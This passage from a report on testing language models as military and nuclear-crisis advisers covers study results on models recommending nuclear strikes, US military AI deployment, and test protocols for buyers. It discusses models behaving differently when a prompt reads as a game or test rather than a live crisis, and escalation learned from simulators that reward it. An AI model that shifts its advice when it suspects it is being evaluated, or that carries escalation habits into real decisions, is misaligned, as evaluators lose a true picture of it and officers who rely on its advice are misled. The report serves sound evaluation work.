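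Jensen and colleagues found smaller effects when they added sentences to their scenarios saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and made no significant difference to the other five models. Changing which country the models advised mattered more. On average, they recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

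Telling the model that the crisis is real may not help much if designers of realistic exercises write the same sentence into their prompts, since the model then has no reason to connect it with real events. It would help more to give the model everything a human adviser would consider, such as where people live, what each option might do to them and how the other side could retaliate. The officer should also replace "win" with the actual aim, which in most crises includes avoiding a larger war.

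The difference could also mislead people in exercises. If a model gives bolder advice when the prompt mentions a game, staff who train with it will get used to bolder advice than it would give in a real crisis. It might also refuse more often in a real crisis, leaving staff without help they had learned to rely on.

### What armed forces already use

American forces have wide access to these models. The US Department of Defense now calls itself the Department of War, and its AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) set out to put leading models "directly in the hands" of three million civilian and military personnel through a service called GenAI.mil. The press release for the strategy, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, gives Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as examples, available at Impact Level 5 and above, a security grade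 that starts with sensitive but unclassified data. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) also describes plans to put commercial models such as Grok on both classified and unclassified networks.

General access does not mean that anyone uses these models for nuclear advice. But another project in the strategy, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

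The release also confirms the name and purpose of Ender's Foundry, a project to speed up AI-enabled simulation and its "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops", which connect simulation with development and with operations. The name presumably comes from Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*, in which a boy commands a real fleet but thinks he is training on a simulator.

The department did not explain in the release what would pass through the loop between simulation and operations. Records of real operations could make a simulator more realistic, and plans or models developed in the simulator could go to units in the field. Both transfers would be useful, but they would move data between exercises and real operations. For example, a planning assistant that searches old documents could find a report from last month's war game and cite it in a briefing on a real crisis. The project's engineers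 would need to keep the exercise label on every document and on every summary a model makes from it.

If a simulator rewards the side that escalates, as Payne's rules did, a model trained in it could learn to escalate and carry that tendency into real operations. This would be harder to notice than a document carried over from an exercise, because no label on the data would reveal it.

War-gaming with AI has also spread through the services and war colleges. One edition of a newsletter on the subject lists work at the US Army Command and General Staff College and a Space Force project to build AI adversaries for war games in orbit (Rwizi, *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 8)*). Later editions list an AI adversary in a NATO war game about an Arctic crisis and Chinese standards for "intelligent wargaming" (Wargaming Weekly, *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 14)*), and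 a Marine Corps tournament between people and AI (Wargaming Weekly (2026), *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 16)*). None of these listings shows how good the advice was.

Progress is uneven. *Midway to Milliseconds*, a case for reform by the policy group ARI, calls the Pentagon's war-gaming infrastructure "stubbornly analog". Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* describes early experiments at the Army War College and elsewhere as "small and disconnected", though the company is arguing for rapid expansion of such work. These accounts and the rollout of GenAI.mil suggest that many officers could be asking models for advice before the people who run war games have properly tested those models.

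AI players can also give false confidence about what an adversary would do. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 13)*, in Wargaming Weekly, reports William Marcellino's fear that people are losing sight of the distinction between war-gaming and computer modelling. A traditional war game shows how people decide, whereas a thousand games in which one model plays both sides show only how that model tends to decide. In Payne's tournament, the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, but the opponent was always another language model, so a planner could not use that figure to predict how a government would respond.

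### What a buyer should ask for

A buyer should ask the supplier to give the model the same decision as a game, as an exercise and as a live event. Everything after the opening of the prompt should be identical, including the facts, the options and the deadline.

| Wording | Opening of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Game | "You are advising Blue in a war game. Recommend Blue's next move." |
| Exercise | "Exercise, exercise, exercise. You are advising Blue's headquarters. Recommend a course of action." |
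| Live | "You are advising Blue's headquarters. These reports describe events now taking place. Recommend a course of action." |

The supplier should report how often the model chose each option and how often it refused under each wording. If the model recommended force in 40% of the runs worded as a game and 5% of those worded as live, its record in war games would be a poor guide to its advice in a crisis.

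A small difference is harder to interpret. The wording may not matter, or the model may have recognised all three prompts as tests. The buyer can partly check this by having engineers take officers' real requests, on matters such as supply or transport, and give them to the model again as moves in a game. If the answers change, the model is sensitive to the framing even for requests that nobody wrote as tests.

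The number of runs also matters. Claude Opus 4.6 did not launch in any of its 30 English runs when the two sides were level. A model with a true launch rate of 10% would still have about a 4% chance of producing that result, so it does little to rule out lower rates. Testers would need 300 runs without a launch to rule out rates above about 1%. The benchmark's five runs per prompt can reveal that a model is inconsistent but cannot show that a rare answer never occurs.

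Jensen and colleagues recommend several other practices that a buyer could write into a contract. Testers should shuffle the options, include "none of the above" among them, change the country that the model advises, and publish refusals. They should also test the complete product, with its instructions, documents and tools, because it may behave differently from the model alone. The results of Payne and Touchent suggest that testers should also vary deadlines and languages. Without a language test, an American and a Japanese officer in the same headquarters could get different advice from the same model and not know why.

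Officers should answer the same questions as the models, since neither Touchent nor Jensen and colleagues had human answers to compare with the models'. The supplier should also repeat the tests after every update. Touchent warns that companies can change their online models without notice, so a test result from March may not apply to the model in use in October.

A buyer worried about false alarms needs one more test, because these studies did not examine whether a model would question the report of an attack. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the options in their study did not include asking for more information. The test could use a briefing like the one in November 1979, with hundreds of missiles on the display and nothing on the working sensors. A good adviser would point out the contradiction and recommend checking the sensors and calling the other command posts before anyone considered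 a response.
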